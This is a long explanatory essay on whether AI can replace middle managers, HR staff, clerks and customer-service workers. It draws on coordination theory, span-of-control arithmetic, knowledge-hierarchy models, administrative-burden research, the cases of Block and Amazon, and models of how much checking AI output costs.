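# Replacing staff with AI: effects on coordination and administrative work, and the evidence from customer service and government

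## What coordination and administration cost an organisation

Companies and public bodies have begun to give artificial intelligence (AI) work that middle managers, human-resources staff, customer-service employees and clerks used to do. This work consists of passing on information, assigning tasks, approving requests, keeping records and checking who is entitled to what. Little of it produces anything that a customer buys, but organisations pay for it because their other work goes wrong without it. Supporters of the change expect AI to do these jobs faster and for less money. Critics answer that some of the work is left for customers, benefit claimants or the remaining employees to do. The disagreement is about what coordination and administration accomplish and who spends time on them.

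### Why work done by many people needs coordination

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg introduces coordination with the example of Ms. Raku, a potter who works alone in her basement. She prepares the clay and forms, glazes and fires the pots, and she coordinates these tasks easily because she does them all herself. Coordination becomes harder when the business grows and one person's work depends on another's. The business then has a coordination cost, which is the time and money it spends fitting people's work together through meetings, messages, reports, approvals and handovers.

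The effort of coordinating people can grow much faster than their number. A group of n people contains n(n-1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 20 people form 190. Brooks (1975) applied this count to software projects in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drawing on his years managing IBM's OS/360 operating system. The count applies where each part of a job has to agree with every other part. It does not apply to reaping wheat, one of the book's examples, because many people can share that work without talking to each other. Brooks thought that in large software projects the effort of communicating soon outgrew the time saved by dividing the work.

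In Brooks's best-known example, three people have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months, and they reach the first monthly milestone a month late. Their manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training the newcomers, that takes three person-months that were not in the plan. The team must also redivide the job among five people, which wastes some finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he acknowledged that this was an oversimplification.

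The measurements he could cite were rough. Joel Aron of IBM had studied nine large programming projects and found that programmers produced about 10,000 instructions per person-year where there were very few interactions, and 1,500 where there were many. Aron counted interactions between parts of the program as well as between programmers, and the systems with the most interactions were presumably also the hardest to write, so coordination explains only some of that gap. Charles Portman, a manager at the computer maker ICL, saw his teams take about twice as long as they had estimated. When he asked them to keep daily logs, he found that programming and debugging filled only half of their working week. The other half went partly to meetings and paperwork, but also to sickness, machine breakdowns and unrelated small jobs.

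OS/360 was also an early case of technology making coordination cheaper. Every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which held all the specifications and memoranda. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and programmers were filing about 150 changed pages a day by hand. The project saved a million dollars by switching to microfiche (miniature photographs of the pages). But Brooks noticed that filing the pages had made people read the changes, and that they stopped reading them once they no longer had to file them. Some of the time that looks wasted on coordination is when people find out what the others are doing.

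People also avoid coordination when it takes too much effort. According to a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity (2026), people do local work whenever they can, because working within their own part of an organisation is easier than working across it and attending meetings doesn't get them promoted. Growing organisations then put more resources into meetings and middle management to compensate. A drop in meeting hours could therefore mean that an organisation needs less coordination, or that its members have stopped doing coordination it still needs.

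### Span of control and management layers

A hierarchy reduces the number of links each person has to maintain. Among 4,096 workers there are more than eight million possible pairs. If each worker instead reports to one manager, who passes on what the others need to know, the worker has one link to maintain. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to that manager. A management layer is one level of managers above the people who do the work, with the head of the organisation as the top layer. Delayering means removing one or more of these layers.

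Span and layers depend on each other. A head with a span of S reaches S people directly, S × S people through one layer of managers below, and so on, each layer multiplying the reach by S. For N workers, Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, therefore writes:

layers = log(N) / log(S), rounded up

With 4,096 workers the numbers come out even, because 4,096 is both 8 to the fourth power and 16 to the third.

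| 4,096 workers | Span of 8 | Span of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers directly above the workers | 512 | 256 |
| Next layer up | 64 | 16 |
| Next layer up | 8 | 1 (the head) |
| Next layer up | 1 (the head) | none |
| Layers | 4 | 3 |
| Managers in total | 585 | 273 |

Doubling the span removes one layer and 312 managers, more than half of them, which is a large saving on payroll. The number of reporting links falls only from 4,680 with a span of 8 to 4,368 with a span of 16, because every worker still has a manager. Farach treats the span as the inverse of the cost of a link, so a manager who spends an eighth of the week on each report can have eight reports. In a 40-hour week, that manager has five hours for each person, but with sixteen reports would have only two and a half. If a new tool halves the work in each link, the 312 posts were surplus. Otherwise, the remaining managers work longer,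 or the workers get less of their attention and sort out more among themselves.

There is no agreed limit on how many direct reports one person can handle. In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to calculate the load by counting a manager's relationships with each subordinate, with every group of subordinates, and among the subordinates themselves. Leth (2026) recounts in *How many direct reports is too many?* that this method gives 44 relationships for four reports, 100 for five and over a thousand for eight. Nobody experiences a thousand relationships, and Leth treats the count as a stylised model. Leth also cites research by Neilson and Wulf in which the average number of direct reports to a chief executive rose from about five in the mid-1980s to nearly ten two decades later. Leth attributes the increase to delayering and budgets rather than to any new finding about how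 much attention a manager has.

The organisation chart leaves out much of the coordination. Brooks described the tree of reporting lines as a structure of authority, and a barely passable approximation of the network through which people communicate. Committees, task forces and staff groups handle communication that the reporting lines don't cover. An organisation can remove a layer of management and spend more hours in committees, but a count of managers will show only the removal.

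### What managers do besides passing on messages

The arithmetic so far treats a manager as someone who relays information. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano offered another reason for hierarchies. In his model, workers meet problems of varying difficulty, and learning to solve them takes effort. Training everybody to solve everything would waste effort on problems that most people rarely meet, and finding the right person to ask also takes effort. So workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest up to specialists who have learned the hard ones. Managers in this model provide expertise, and the organisation spends less effort on learning but more on communication.

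The span in such a hierarchy depends on how many problems each worker passes up and how long the manager spends on each. In an invented example, each worker meets 40 problems a week, solves 36 alone and takes the other four to the manager, who spends an hour on each. A manager with 40 hours a week can support ten workers. If better training lets each worker solve 38, the manager can support twenty, provided that the remaining two problems still take an hour each. But those two may well be the hardest, and if they take two hours each, the span stays at ten, although the manager answers half as many questions. Passing a case to someone more expert is called escalation, and the term also covers cases that an AI system passes to a person.

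The gain from organising expertise like this can be large. Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* estimates, from the earnings and organisation of US lawyers, that working in hierarchies raised the industry's output by at least 30 per cent. The estimate comes from fitting a model of knowledge hierarchies to the data, so it depends on that model being roughly right about how law firms work. Still, it is a reason not to treat managers' pay as pure overhead.

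Relaying information and answering hard questions leave out a good deal of a manager's day. The functions that an organisation has to place somewhere, whoever or whatever performs them, are these:

- Relaying information up, down and sideways. Brooks considered this a manager's chief daily task, ahead of making decisions, because policies that the manager took for common knowledge kept turning out to be unknown to someone on the team.
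- Allocating work: dividing it up, setting the schedule, and obtaining the people and money.
- Deciding, above all where a choice is hard to reverse. Farach gives the example of a newsroom in which AI drafts the routine briefs and an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story.
- Settling disputes, between colleagues or between teams that want the same resources.
- Developing people, through training, feedback and judgements about who is ready for more.
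- Answering for results, which includes taking the blame.

Human-resources staff do several of these things for the whole organisation. They recruit, administer pay and leave, explain the rules, arrange training and hear grievances. Some of these tasks are mostly handling information. A grievance or a dismissal also needs someone who has the authority to decide it and will have to defend the decision later.

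### Automation and augmentation

AI can automate this work by doing a task in place of a person, or augment it by helping a person who still does the task. A chatbot that settles a refund with the customer automates a service employee's job, while a program that drafts a reply for the employee to correct and send augments it. As Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) define the terms in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, the performance of automation does not depend on the user's skill, whereas augmentation extends whatever ability the user already has.

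AI can also automate or augment work higher up in an organisation. A firm may let AI answer the questions that junior staff used to take to an expert, or it may give the expert a tool for answering them faster. Products often do both. Xu and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which automates when it writes whole blocks of code and augments when it offers suggestions as a programmer types.

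Automation seldom eliminates human work on a task, because somebody has to check the output. Older rule-based software tended either to produce the right answer or to fail visibly. Generative AI, the kind that composes text or code, can produce a wrong answer that looks right to anyone who does not know the subject. Xu and colleagues conclude that firms must keep some of the expertise that AI appears to replace, to verify its output. This checking and correcting, called validation, takes time from people who usually have another job to do. Formal models of AI in hierarchies differ on how much validation remains and whose time it takes.

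### Administrative work outside the payroll

Citizens and customers also do administrative work for organisations, such as filling in tax returns. Administrative burden is the time, effort and stress of dealing with an organisation as a citizen or customer. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan developed the standard account of it in public administration, and Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided it into three parts in *Administrative Burden*.

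Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. They can be enough to stop people from using the service. Moynihan and colleagues cite surveys about the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US payment to people on low earnings, in which 43 per cent of eligible people did not know of the programme and 33 per cent wrongly believed they did not qualify. Reminders from the tax authority raised take-up by 41 per cent among people who had not claimed at first.

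Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, providing documents and repeatedly proving one's circumstances. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the sense of losing control over one's affairs. In one survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 per cent said they would not apply. Many of those gave reasons such as not wanting to depend on the government or not wanting other shoppers to see them using the stamps.

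Burden in this sense differs from red tape. Moynihan told the journalist Kalena Thomhave that red tape is mostly about the rules themselves, and burden about how people experience them. A burden can serve a good purpose, such as stopping people from claiming benefits they are not entitled to. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the size of a burden, and how it is divided between the state and the individual, are often political choices. In Wisconsin, the burden of claiming Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, changed with the politics of three successive governors. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published Herd and Moynihan's later book on the subject, says burdens tend to weigh most on disadvantaged people, who have the least money and energy to deal with them.

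Private companies impose the same kinds of burden. Martin, Delaney and Doyle list switching insurer and returning goods alongside applying for welfare. The work behind an administrative task can therefore fall on the remaining staff, managers, customers or citizens, but the organisation's accounts cover only the work of staff and managers. Governments sometimes count the public's effort too. ResponsiveGov's *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security removed 21 million hours of burden on the public, equal to a year's work for about 10,500 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. Counting hours misses most of the stress and stigma, but it lets the public's effort be compared with that of staff.

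Whether AI has reduced administration therefore depends on the total effort of all these parties, before and after, for the same service. Headcount is not enough to judge this, and neither are total hours if the service has shrunk, because a benefits office also saves effort when eligible people give up. For example, an office might replace ten clerks, who together worked 16,000 hours a year, with an automated system. If its remaining staff then spent 3,000 hours a year correcting the system's mistakes, and each of its 60,000 claimants spent 20 minutes more than before, or 20,000 hours in total, the office would have ten fewer salaries to pay, but claiming and granting the benefit would take 7,000 more hours. If each claimant spent only five extra minutes, the total would fall by 8,000 hours.

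## The case for letting AI take over coordination from managers

Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, believes that AI can do most of what companies have needed middle managers for. He and Roelof Botha of the venture-capital firm Sequoia made the argument in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay published on 31 March 2026. Block had laid off about 4,000 people, some 40 per cent of its staff, the month before, according to Munis (2026), in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*. Dorsey and Botha argue that layers of managers slow information down, so a company without them would act faster and its remaining staff would spend less time in meetings.

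### Hierarchy as a way of passing on information

Dorsey and Botha start with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups formed a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of about 5,000. At each level a commander gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. Dorsey and Botha say the army was structured this way because one leader can effectively manage only three to eight people. An organisation that keeps to this limit has to add layers as it grows, and each layer slows the flow of information.

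Their own example exceeds the limit twice, since a century contained ten groups and a legion ten cohorts. Leth's figures for chief executives, who average nearly ten direct reports, don't fit it either. But the argument requires only that there be some limit far below the size of a large company.

Dorsey and Botha then trace the same structure through the Prussian general staff, which reformers created after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, to the American railways. In the 1850s, Daniel McCallum drew what they call the first organisation chart, for a line of more than 500 miles on which trains were colliding. Several technology companies have since tried to work with less hierarchy. The music service Spotify organised itself into small mixed teams, the shoe retailer Zappos abolished management titles, and the games company Valve had no formal hierarchy. By their account, Spotify moved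 back towards conventional management as it grew, many people left Zappos, and Valve's model was hard to extend beyond a few hundred employees.

Dorsey and Botha conclude that large companies return to hierarchy because no other way of routing information has been powerful enough. If so, a technology that routes it better would remove the need for layers of management. But these companies may have returned to hierarchy because they also needed managers for other things, such as settling disputes, in which case better information would not have been enough. Dorsey and Botha don't test which explanation is right.

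### A company run from its records

Most companies that use AI give each employee an assistant and leave the reporting lines as they are. Dorsey and Botha want to automate coordination itself. They think a company needs an up-to-date model of its own operations to do this, which they call a company world model, and a similar model of its customers.

Block's staff work mainly remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code, designs and plans exist as written records. AI would read these continuously and keep an account of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are going. Employees could use it to find out what another team was doing without waiting for two managers to talk.

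The customer model would be built from payments. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", because people lie in surveys, while purchases and repayments record what they did. Block sees the buyer's side of many transactions through its Cash App and the seller's side through Square, its service for merchants. In one of their examples, the system recognises that a restaurant will soon run short of cash before a quiet season. It puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it to the owner, although no product manager planned the offer. When the system cannot assemble what a customer needs because Block lacks a capability, that capability goes on the list of things to build. AI would therefore take over some decisions about what the company should work on, as well as the job of passing on information.

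Three kinds of job would remain. Individual contributors build and run the products and systems, using the world model for the context that a manager used to supply. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem that cuts across teams. One of them might spend 90 days on why a certain type of merchant leaves Block, with full authority to draw on several teams' resources. Player-coaches develop the people around them while still writing code or designing products. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers above these roles.

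People would also keep the decisions that the system should not make alone, especially ethical questions, new situations and cases where a mistake could threaten the company's survival. So the plan automates relaying information and divides much of the rest of a manager's job among employees with other titles. People would still have to do some coordination. For example, two directly responsible individuals may want the same engineers in the same month, and the essay does not explain who would decide between them.

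Dorsey and Botha present all this as an early attempt, and warn that parts of it "will likely break before they work".

### Amazon's reasons for removing layers

Amazon has removed managers on a larger scale and has made much the same complaint about layers. In a September 2024 note to staff, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote that fast hiring had added managers and layers. As a result, he said, people held pre-meetings to prepare for the pre-meetings before a decision meeting, a longer line of managers felt they had to review each topic, and project leaders made fewer recommendations because they expected someone else to decide. He argued that most of Amazon's decisions were easy to reverse and did not justify the delay.

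Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, asked each senior executive's organisation to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15 per cent by the end of March 2025. A department with 800 contributors and 100 managers could do that by making 12 of the managers contributors, without dismissing anyone. Amazon met the goal by combining teams and moving some managers down a level, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the ‘Way to Get Ahead’ at Amazon*. Jassy distinguished bureaucracy from process, which he thought a large company needed. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that as companies add managers, "unneeded processes get layered on that add little value".

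AI was not among the reasons in the 2024 note, but it appeared in October 2025, when Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. The company told staff that AI was letting firms innovate much faster, and that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. This was a reason to move faster, not a claim that AI could do the managers' work. Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" (Axios, *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*, 2025). He blamed the surplus of people and layers on years of rapid growth. When Amazon (2026) announced a further 16,000 cuts in January, it again cited layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI.

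Amazon's statements therefore support Dorsey and Botha's claim that layers of management slow decisions, but not their proposed solution. The company said in October that teams were already moving faster, though it published no measurements with the claim.

### Cheaper communication and wider spans

Economists have a more general reason to expect that AI will let each manager handle more people. In Garicano's model, managers are experts, and the time they have for hard questions limits how many workers they can support. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that better communication technology raises this limit by letting the expert deal with more problems in the same time. If each worker brings four one-hour problems a week, a manager with 40 hours for them can support ten workers. If AI collects the background to each problem beforehand and the manager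 needs only half an hour, the manager can support twenty.

Workers may ask more questions once asking is easier. If each brought eight problems a week at half an hour each, a manager could again supervise only ten workers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg still expect experts to direct larger teams of people who know less. They also expect the experts to earn much more and the workers just below them to lose out, since those workers' knowledge was valuable partly because it saved the experts time.

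AI can also answer workers' questions directly, which has different consequences. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, found that making knowledge easier to acquire affects wages in the opposite way to making communication easier. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* compares firms in the United States and seven European countries, and shows a similar contrast in who makes decisions with older technologies. Where plant managers had planning software and production workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they had more autonomy and spans of control were wider. Both groups had less autonomy where firms used data networks. An AI system that answers an employee's questions and also reports the employee's progress to headquarters resembles both kinds of technology,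 so the older evidence doesn't settle whether the employee will have more freedom or less.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it is hard to put into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, for instance by extracting the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work, and it lets headquarters process far more data than any group of managers could.

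Their model compares a firm in which local managers own the shops or equipment they work with and one in which headquarters owns everything. A café manager who owns the shop and its ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because that knowledge would still pay if the manager fell out with the franchise. As long as such knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, local ownership gives the better result in the model. Once it can, headquarters gains by making the local units fit together, and central ownership is certain to be better if:

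λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Here N is the number of local units and K is the number that headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get alone. With ten units and an α of 0.2, λ must be at least about 2.5 if headquarters can process five units, but only about 1.25 if AI lets it process all ten.

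Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their examples from retailing, decades before generative AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that the shop manager's job was only to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers then chose what each store would stock. These cases make central control plausible where the same decisions recur every day and can be checked quickly against sales data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions will remain better where someone has to read a face or a voice, where a situation is too rare to have left much data, or where conditions are changing fast. Laws may also require a person to decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such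 cases to become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with what Dorsey, Botha and Jassy tell employees, which is that removing management layers will give the people closest to the customer more power to decide. The computer system at Mrs. Fields also saved managers' time, but by taking decisions away from the shops. The same information that lets an engineer act without asking a manager also lets headquarters give the engineer more detailed instructions.

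### A firm staffed by copies

Dorsey and Botha's company still employs thousands of people. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further and imagines a firm in which AI does every job, including all the management. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He argues that most people think too much about how clever each AI would be, and too little about the fact that a firm can copy and merge AIs because they are software.

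Patel uses the example of Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. An AI equivalent could run as many copies of itself as it had chips for. The copies could replace all of Google's middle managers, whom Patel numbers at 30,000, review every change to the code and plan every product. Because they would share the same aims and judgement, the firm would not have to worry about managers serving their own interests. A central version would absorb what all the copies had learned, either through summaries or through direct changes to the numbers that make up the AI. The copies would exchange their internal representations without putting them into words, which Patel expects would leave almost no miscommunication.

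That would remove most of the reasons coordination is expensive. A company of Google's size could coordinate its work as easily as Mintzberg's lone potter. Patel also thinks firms would grow much larger, since a company can expand as long as organising work internally is cheaper than buying it from others.

Patel is 25 per cent confident that this roughly describes such firms, and he names some limits. The firm would still need profits and losses to find out whether its plans were good. Its shareholders would know almost nothing compared with the AI running it, so the problem of supervising managers would move up to the owners. Patel also sees a reason to keep some of the effort of communicating. AI workers would have to work out what mattered if they had to put their findings into short messages, but not if they could copy everything across. Brooks's programmers had likewise kept up with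 changes only while they had to file them by hand.

### What the case depends on

A company can successfully replace its managers with today's AI only if the managers mostly relay information, the company's work leaves records that a machine can read, and AI's summaries of those records are reliable enough to act on.

The possible saving depends heavily on how much time managers spend relaying information. Suppose again that a manager has eight reports and spends five hours a week on each. If three of those hours go on relaying information and AI takes over all of it, the manager could have twenty reports. If only one hour goes on relaying, the manager could have ten. The larger saving is most plausible in big companies with many layers, where managers spend much of the week briefing other managers, as in Jassy's description of Amazon. It is least plausible in a law firm, where the senior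 partner is the one who can answer the hard questions, or in a workplace full of trainees. A firm of fifteen people may have no middle layer to remove. In Farach's model, decisions that still need a person limit the span, however much AI reduces the rest of the manager's work.

Machine-readable records are easiest to get in a software company whose staff work remotely. On a building site or a hospital ward, people settle many things by talking and write most of them down nowhere. The same happens in offices. In the note asking for fewer managers, Jassy also ordered Amazon's staff back to the office five days a week, because he thought people collaborated and invented more easily in person. Some of what they say there won't reach a company world model unless Amazon records it.

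The half of Dorsey and Botha's plan that deals with customers suits even fewer firms. Block sees millions of payments a day, but a manufacturer with a dozen large customers probably learns more from talking to them than from their payments. Payment data also doesn't show people's reasons, such as whether a merchant accepted a loan to open a second shop or to save the one they have.

Imperfect AI summaries can still be an improvement, because managers lose information too. If three managers in a row each pass on 90 per cent of what matters, only 73 per cent arrives, and a system that read the original records and kept 85 per cent would do better. But its mistakes would spread further than a manager's, which mislead one team, because everyone who consults the same world model receives the same error. Dorsey and Botha give no figures for how often Block's model is wrong.

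Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, argue in *The Headless Firm* (2026) that the cost of coordination could come to depend on the number of tasks instead of the number of links. If every AI service connects once to a shared standard, 20 services need 20 connections, whereas linking every pair would take 190. But the saving lasts only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of services involved in it, which requires reusable tests. Software companies already have many such tests, but a firm whose every project is different would have to devise new checks each time, and people would probably have to carry them out.

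Checking also matters more where mistakes are expensive. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) derives flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control if more capable AI adds no more to costs than more skilled people do. It then adds the expected cost of errors, legal trouble and lost reputation to the price of using AI. In heavily regulated industries such as healthcare and finance, these costs can keep people in jobs that AI would otherwise do more cheaply. Block has some of the best records for Dorsey and Botha's plan, but it also lends money, and acting on a wrong summary can be especially costly in that industry.

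## Two replies: the work moves to other people, or only its routine part can be replaced

Critics of plans like Dorsey and Botha's make two objections. The first is that replacing staff with AI creates new work for other people, because employees have to check what the AI produces and customers have to do things that staff once did for them. The remaining staff may therefore end up busier than before. The second is that AI can take over routine coordination but not decisions with serious consequences, so a company can remove only some of its managers. In that case the remaining staff will have less to do, but at some point the company won't be able to remove another layer of managers even if the AI improves.

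### Checking answers that look right

Xu and colleagues use a version of Garicano's model to work out the effects of checking. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and every level is equally common. A worker with a knowledge level of 0.4 solves the easiest 40 per cent and escalates the rest to an expert, who can solve anything. The experts represent middle managers who deal with exceptions and check quality. More knowledgeable workers earn more but escalate fewer problems, so the firm must balance what it pays workers against what it pays experts.

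Xu and colleagues then add an AI system that does the easiest tasks on its own and gets some of them wrong. Because the wrong answers can look right, the firm in the model has its workers check every output. If doing a task by hand takes one unit of time, each automated task still takes this much human time:

checking time + error rate × correction time

They assume that checking a task and correcting it each take less time than doing it, but together take more. In one of their numerical examples, doing the task takes 1 unit of time, checking takes 0.4 and correcting takes 0.8. If the AI gets a tenth of the tasks wrong, each task takes 0.48 units of human time, and the firm saves about half the labour. It would still save a little if the AI got 70 per cent of them wrong. But if checking took 0.9 units, as it might for a legal brief in which somebody has to look up every citation, the saving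 would disappear once the AI got one task in eight wrong. Whether automation saves labour can therefore depend more on how long checking takes than on how often the AI is wrong.

As AI takes on harder work, the firm also needs more knowledgeable workers to check it, and their higher wages offset part of the saving.

### Four places to put AI

In the case described so far, the AI automates workers' tasks. In the model, a firm can also use it to augment workers, or to automate or augment the experts' job. The choice affects who does the checking and whom the firm hires.

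| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker's job** | AI does the easier tasks and workers check them. The firm hires fewer workers, who know more. | AI helps workers with problems beyond their knowledge, and experts check the results. The firm hires workers who know less. |
| **Expert's job** | AI answers workers' questions, and experts check the work that follows. The firm hires workers who know less. | AI looks up information or drafts advice, so experts answer faster. The firm hires workers who know less. |

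Only one of the four designs raises the knowledge that a firm wants from new workers. Xu and colleagues connect this to research on US employment after 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the number of early-career workers fell by about 13 per cent, while senior employment held steady or rose. The falls were largest where firms used AI mainly to automate work. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that the need for checking caused the falls.

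### Why spans can narrow before they widen

Xu and colleagues find that even when AI helps everybody get through more work, the span of control (the number of workers each expert supports) can shrink at first. Higher productivity should let each expert support more workers, but the firm also changes whom it employs.

The table below applies their formulas to a firm that handles 1,000 problems at a time and automates workers' tasks. It uses their values for wages, checking and correcting, with an error rate of 10 per cent.

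| Share of tasks AI does | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 297 | 3.37 |
| 40 per cent | 792 | 244 | 3.25 |
| 80 per cent | 584 | 100 | 5.84 |

When AI takes over 40 per cent of the tasks, the firm needs 208 fewer workers. With fewer wages to pay, it can afford workers who know more and escalate fewer problems. The number of experts falls by a slightly smaller proportion than the number of workers, so the span (workers per expert) narrows slightly. When AI does 80 per cent of the tasks, the workers must be able to solve at least 80 per cent of all problems to check its output. They then escalate no more than 20 per cent, the number of experts drops by two-thirds, and the span widens.

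The number of experts falls from the start here, so a narrower span doesn't mean that the firm has more managers. The number can rise, however, when AI augments workers. In another calculation with their formulas, where consulting an expert takes longer, workers solve 65 per cent of problems alone and 1,000 workers need 280 experts. The firm then introduces AI that can help with 45 per cent of the problems workers can't solve, which cuts the average time experts spend on each of these problems by about a quarter. But the firm also saves on wages by hiring workers who can solve only half of all problems alone, so more problems need an expert, and the firm needs 308 experts. The number falls below 280 only when the AI can help with nearly nine-tenths of the problems workers can't solve.

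Xu and colleagues describe the span narrowing and then widening in all four designs, but under their formulas the initial narrowing happens only in certain conditions. When AI automates workers' tasks, the span narrows at first only if workers could solve fewer than half of the problems without AI. When AI augments workers or experts, it narrows at first only if workers could solve more than half. A firm therefore needs to know how much its staff already handle alone to predict how AI will change its spans.

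In the model, if AI that automates workers' tasks becomes capable and reliable enough, the firm needs no separate experts and has a single layer of staff. This is close to what Dorsey and Botha want, but everyone in that layer has an expert's knowledge. Xu and colleagues warn that a firm that removes managers before AI reaches that point may have nobody free to handle exceptions and check quality.

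They think their predictions fit software, law and finance best, because answers in those fields are usually right or wrong and errors are expensive. Their model probably overstates how well checking works, because it assumes that people catch every error and don't grow careless as errors become rarer. It also leaves out much of a manager's job, such as settling disputes and developing staff, so it gives no evidence about what happens to that work when the experts go.

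### Passing effort to customers

A firm has a reason to limit the hours its employees spend checking, because it pays for them, but it doesn't pay for its customers' time. In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI moves a great deal of labour from workers to consumers. He compares it with the washing machine, which put laundresses out of work and left their former clients to do the washing themselves. Families then began to wash more clothes, more often. Self-checkout and online travel booking also moved work to customers, and Frey expects AI to do the same in law, medicine and accounting.

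Frey points out that a paid job disappears whether a company gives the task to a machine or to the customer. Labour statistics don't include the customer's hours, so productivity appears to rise in both cases. Customers may not notice the lost time either, because people tend to overlook what they give up when they spend time instead of money.

Many people who take on this work still gain. One family used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, and got it reduced from $195,000 to under $33,000. They might never have hired a professional to do that. People in such cases choose to do the work, but a customer who has already paid for a service and can't reach anyone to fix it has less choice. Robert M. Kaplan of Stanford, writing in Lookout, describes the time and effort these customers spend as a hidden tax.

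Even a small loss of customers' time can outweigh what the company saves. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) cites an estimate that chatbots reduce a company's costs by up to $0.70 per contact. If one customer in ten needed an extra half-hour to get a problem solved, customers would lose an average of three minutes per contact. If their time is worth more than $14 an hour, they would lose more than the company gained, unless it passed on some of the saving in lower prices.

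A company may profit from inconveniencing its customers. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a service department in which the first person a customer reaches can offer little or no compensation. Anyone who wants more has to go to the trouble of escalating the complaint. Customers with smaller claims and some with false ones give up, so the company pays out less. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account of the research for general readers, gives the example of an Indian call centre for a seller of language courses. Its first-level staff could not give refunds, and they told anyone who insisted on one to ring the US headquarters during business hours.

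Dukes and Zhu wrote before companies had today's chatbots, but a chatbot without the authority to give refunds could do the same job as those first-level staff. Suppose 1,000 customers who are each owed $30 contact the chatbot, and 200 of them give up. The company keeps the $6,000 it owes them, on top of any wages it saves. The customers who gave up also raise its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human agent.

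This is most likely to be profitable where customers have few alternatives. Where they can easily leave, the company has a reason to use AI to improve the service. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a firm whose customers see how good each type of service is and decide whether to use the chatbot, wait for a human agent or go elsewhere. A chatbot costs a fixed sum to train and can then handle an almost unlimited number of requests. In some of their numerical examples, the firm introduces a chatbot without cutting staff and finds it worthwhile to have human agents give better service than before.

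That result depends on customers knowing what service they will get and being able to refuse it. People often learn how bad a company's complaints process is only after they buy something. Benefit claimants usually can't take their claim to another office, so a public body won't lose them if it makes claiming harder. Experiments in which human agents step into chatbot conversations show how much effort a company could save its customers, but a company that profits from that effort may not want to reduce it.

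### Decisions that AI cannot make cheaper

Farach accepts that AI will make coordination cheaper and asks how far the saving can go. In his model, each person who reports to a manager takes up a share c of the manager's time:

c = f + (c0 − f) / (1 + gK)

Here c0 is the share before the manager has any AI, K is the AI's capability, and g is how effectively that capability reduces routine coordination. The remaining part, f, is the time for decisions that AI cannot take over. As K grows, the fraction on the right shrinks towards zero and c falls towards f. The span is S = 1/c, so it cannot exceed 1/f.

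In the company with 4,096 workers and a span of 8, c0 is 0.125. Suppose AI improves enough for gK to reach 7. If f is zero, c falls to 0.125/8, the span rises to 64 and the company needs two layers of managers. If f is 0.05, which is two hours of a manager's 40-hour week for each report, c falls to 0.05 + 0.075/8, or about 0.059. The span then rises only to about 17, and the company needs three layers.

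| gK | Span and layers if f = 0 | Span and layers if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, four layers | 8, four layers |
| 1 | 16, three layers | 11.4, four layers |
| 3 | 32, three layers | 14.5, four layers |
| 7 | 64, two layers | 16.8, three layers |
| 31 | 256, two layers | 19.1, three layers |
| Unlimited | Unlimited, one layer | 20, three layers |

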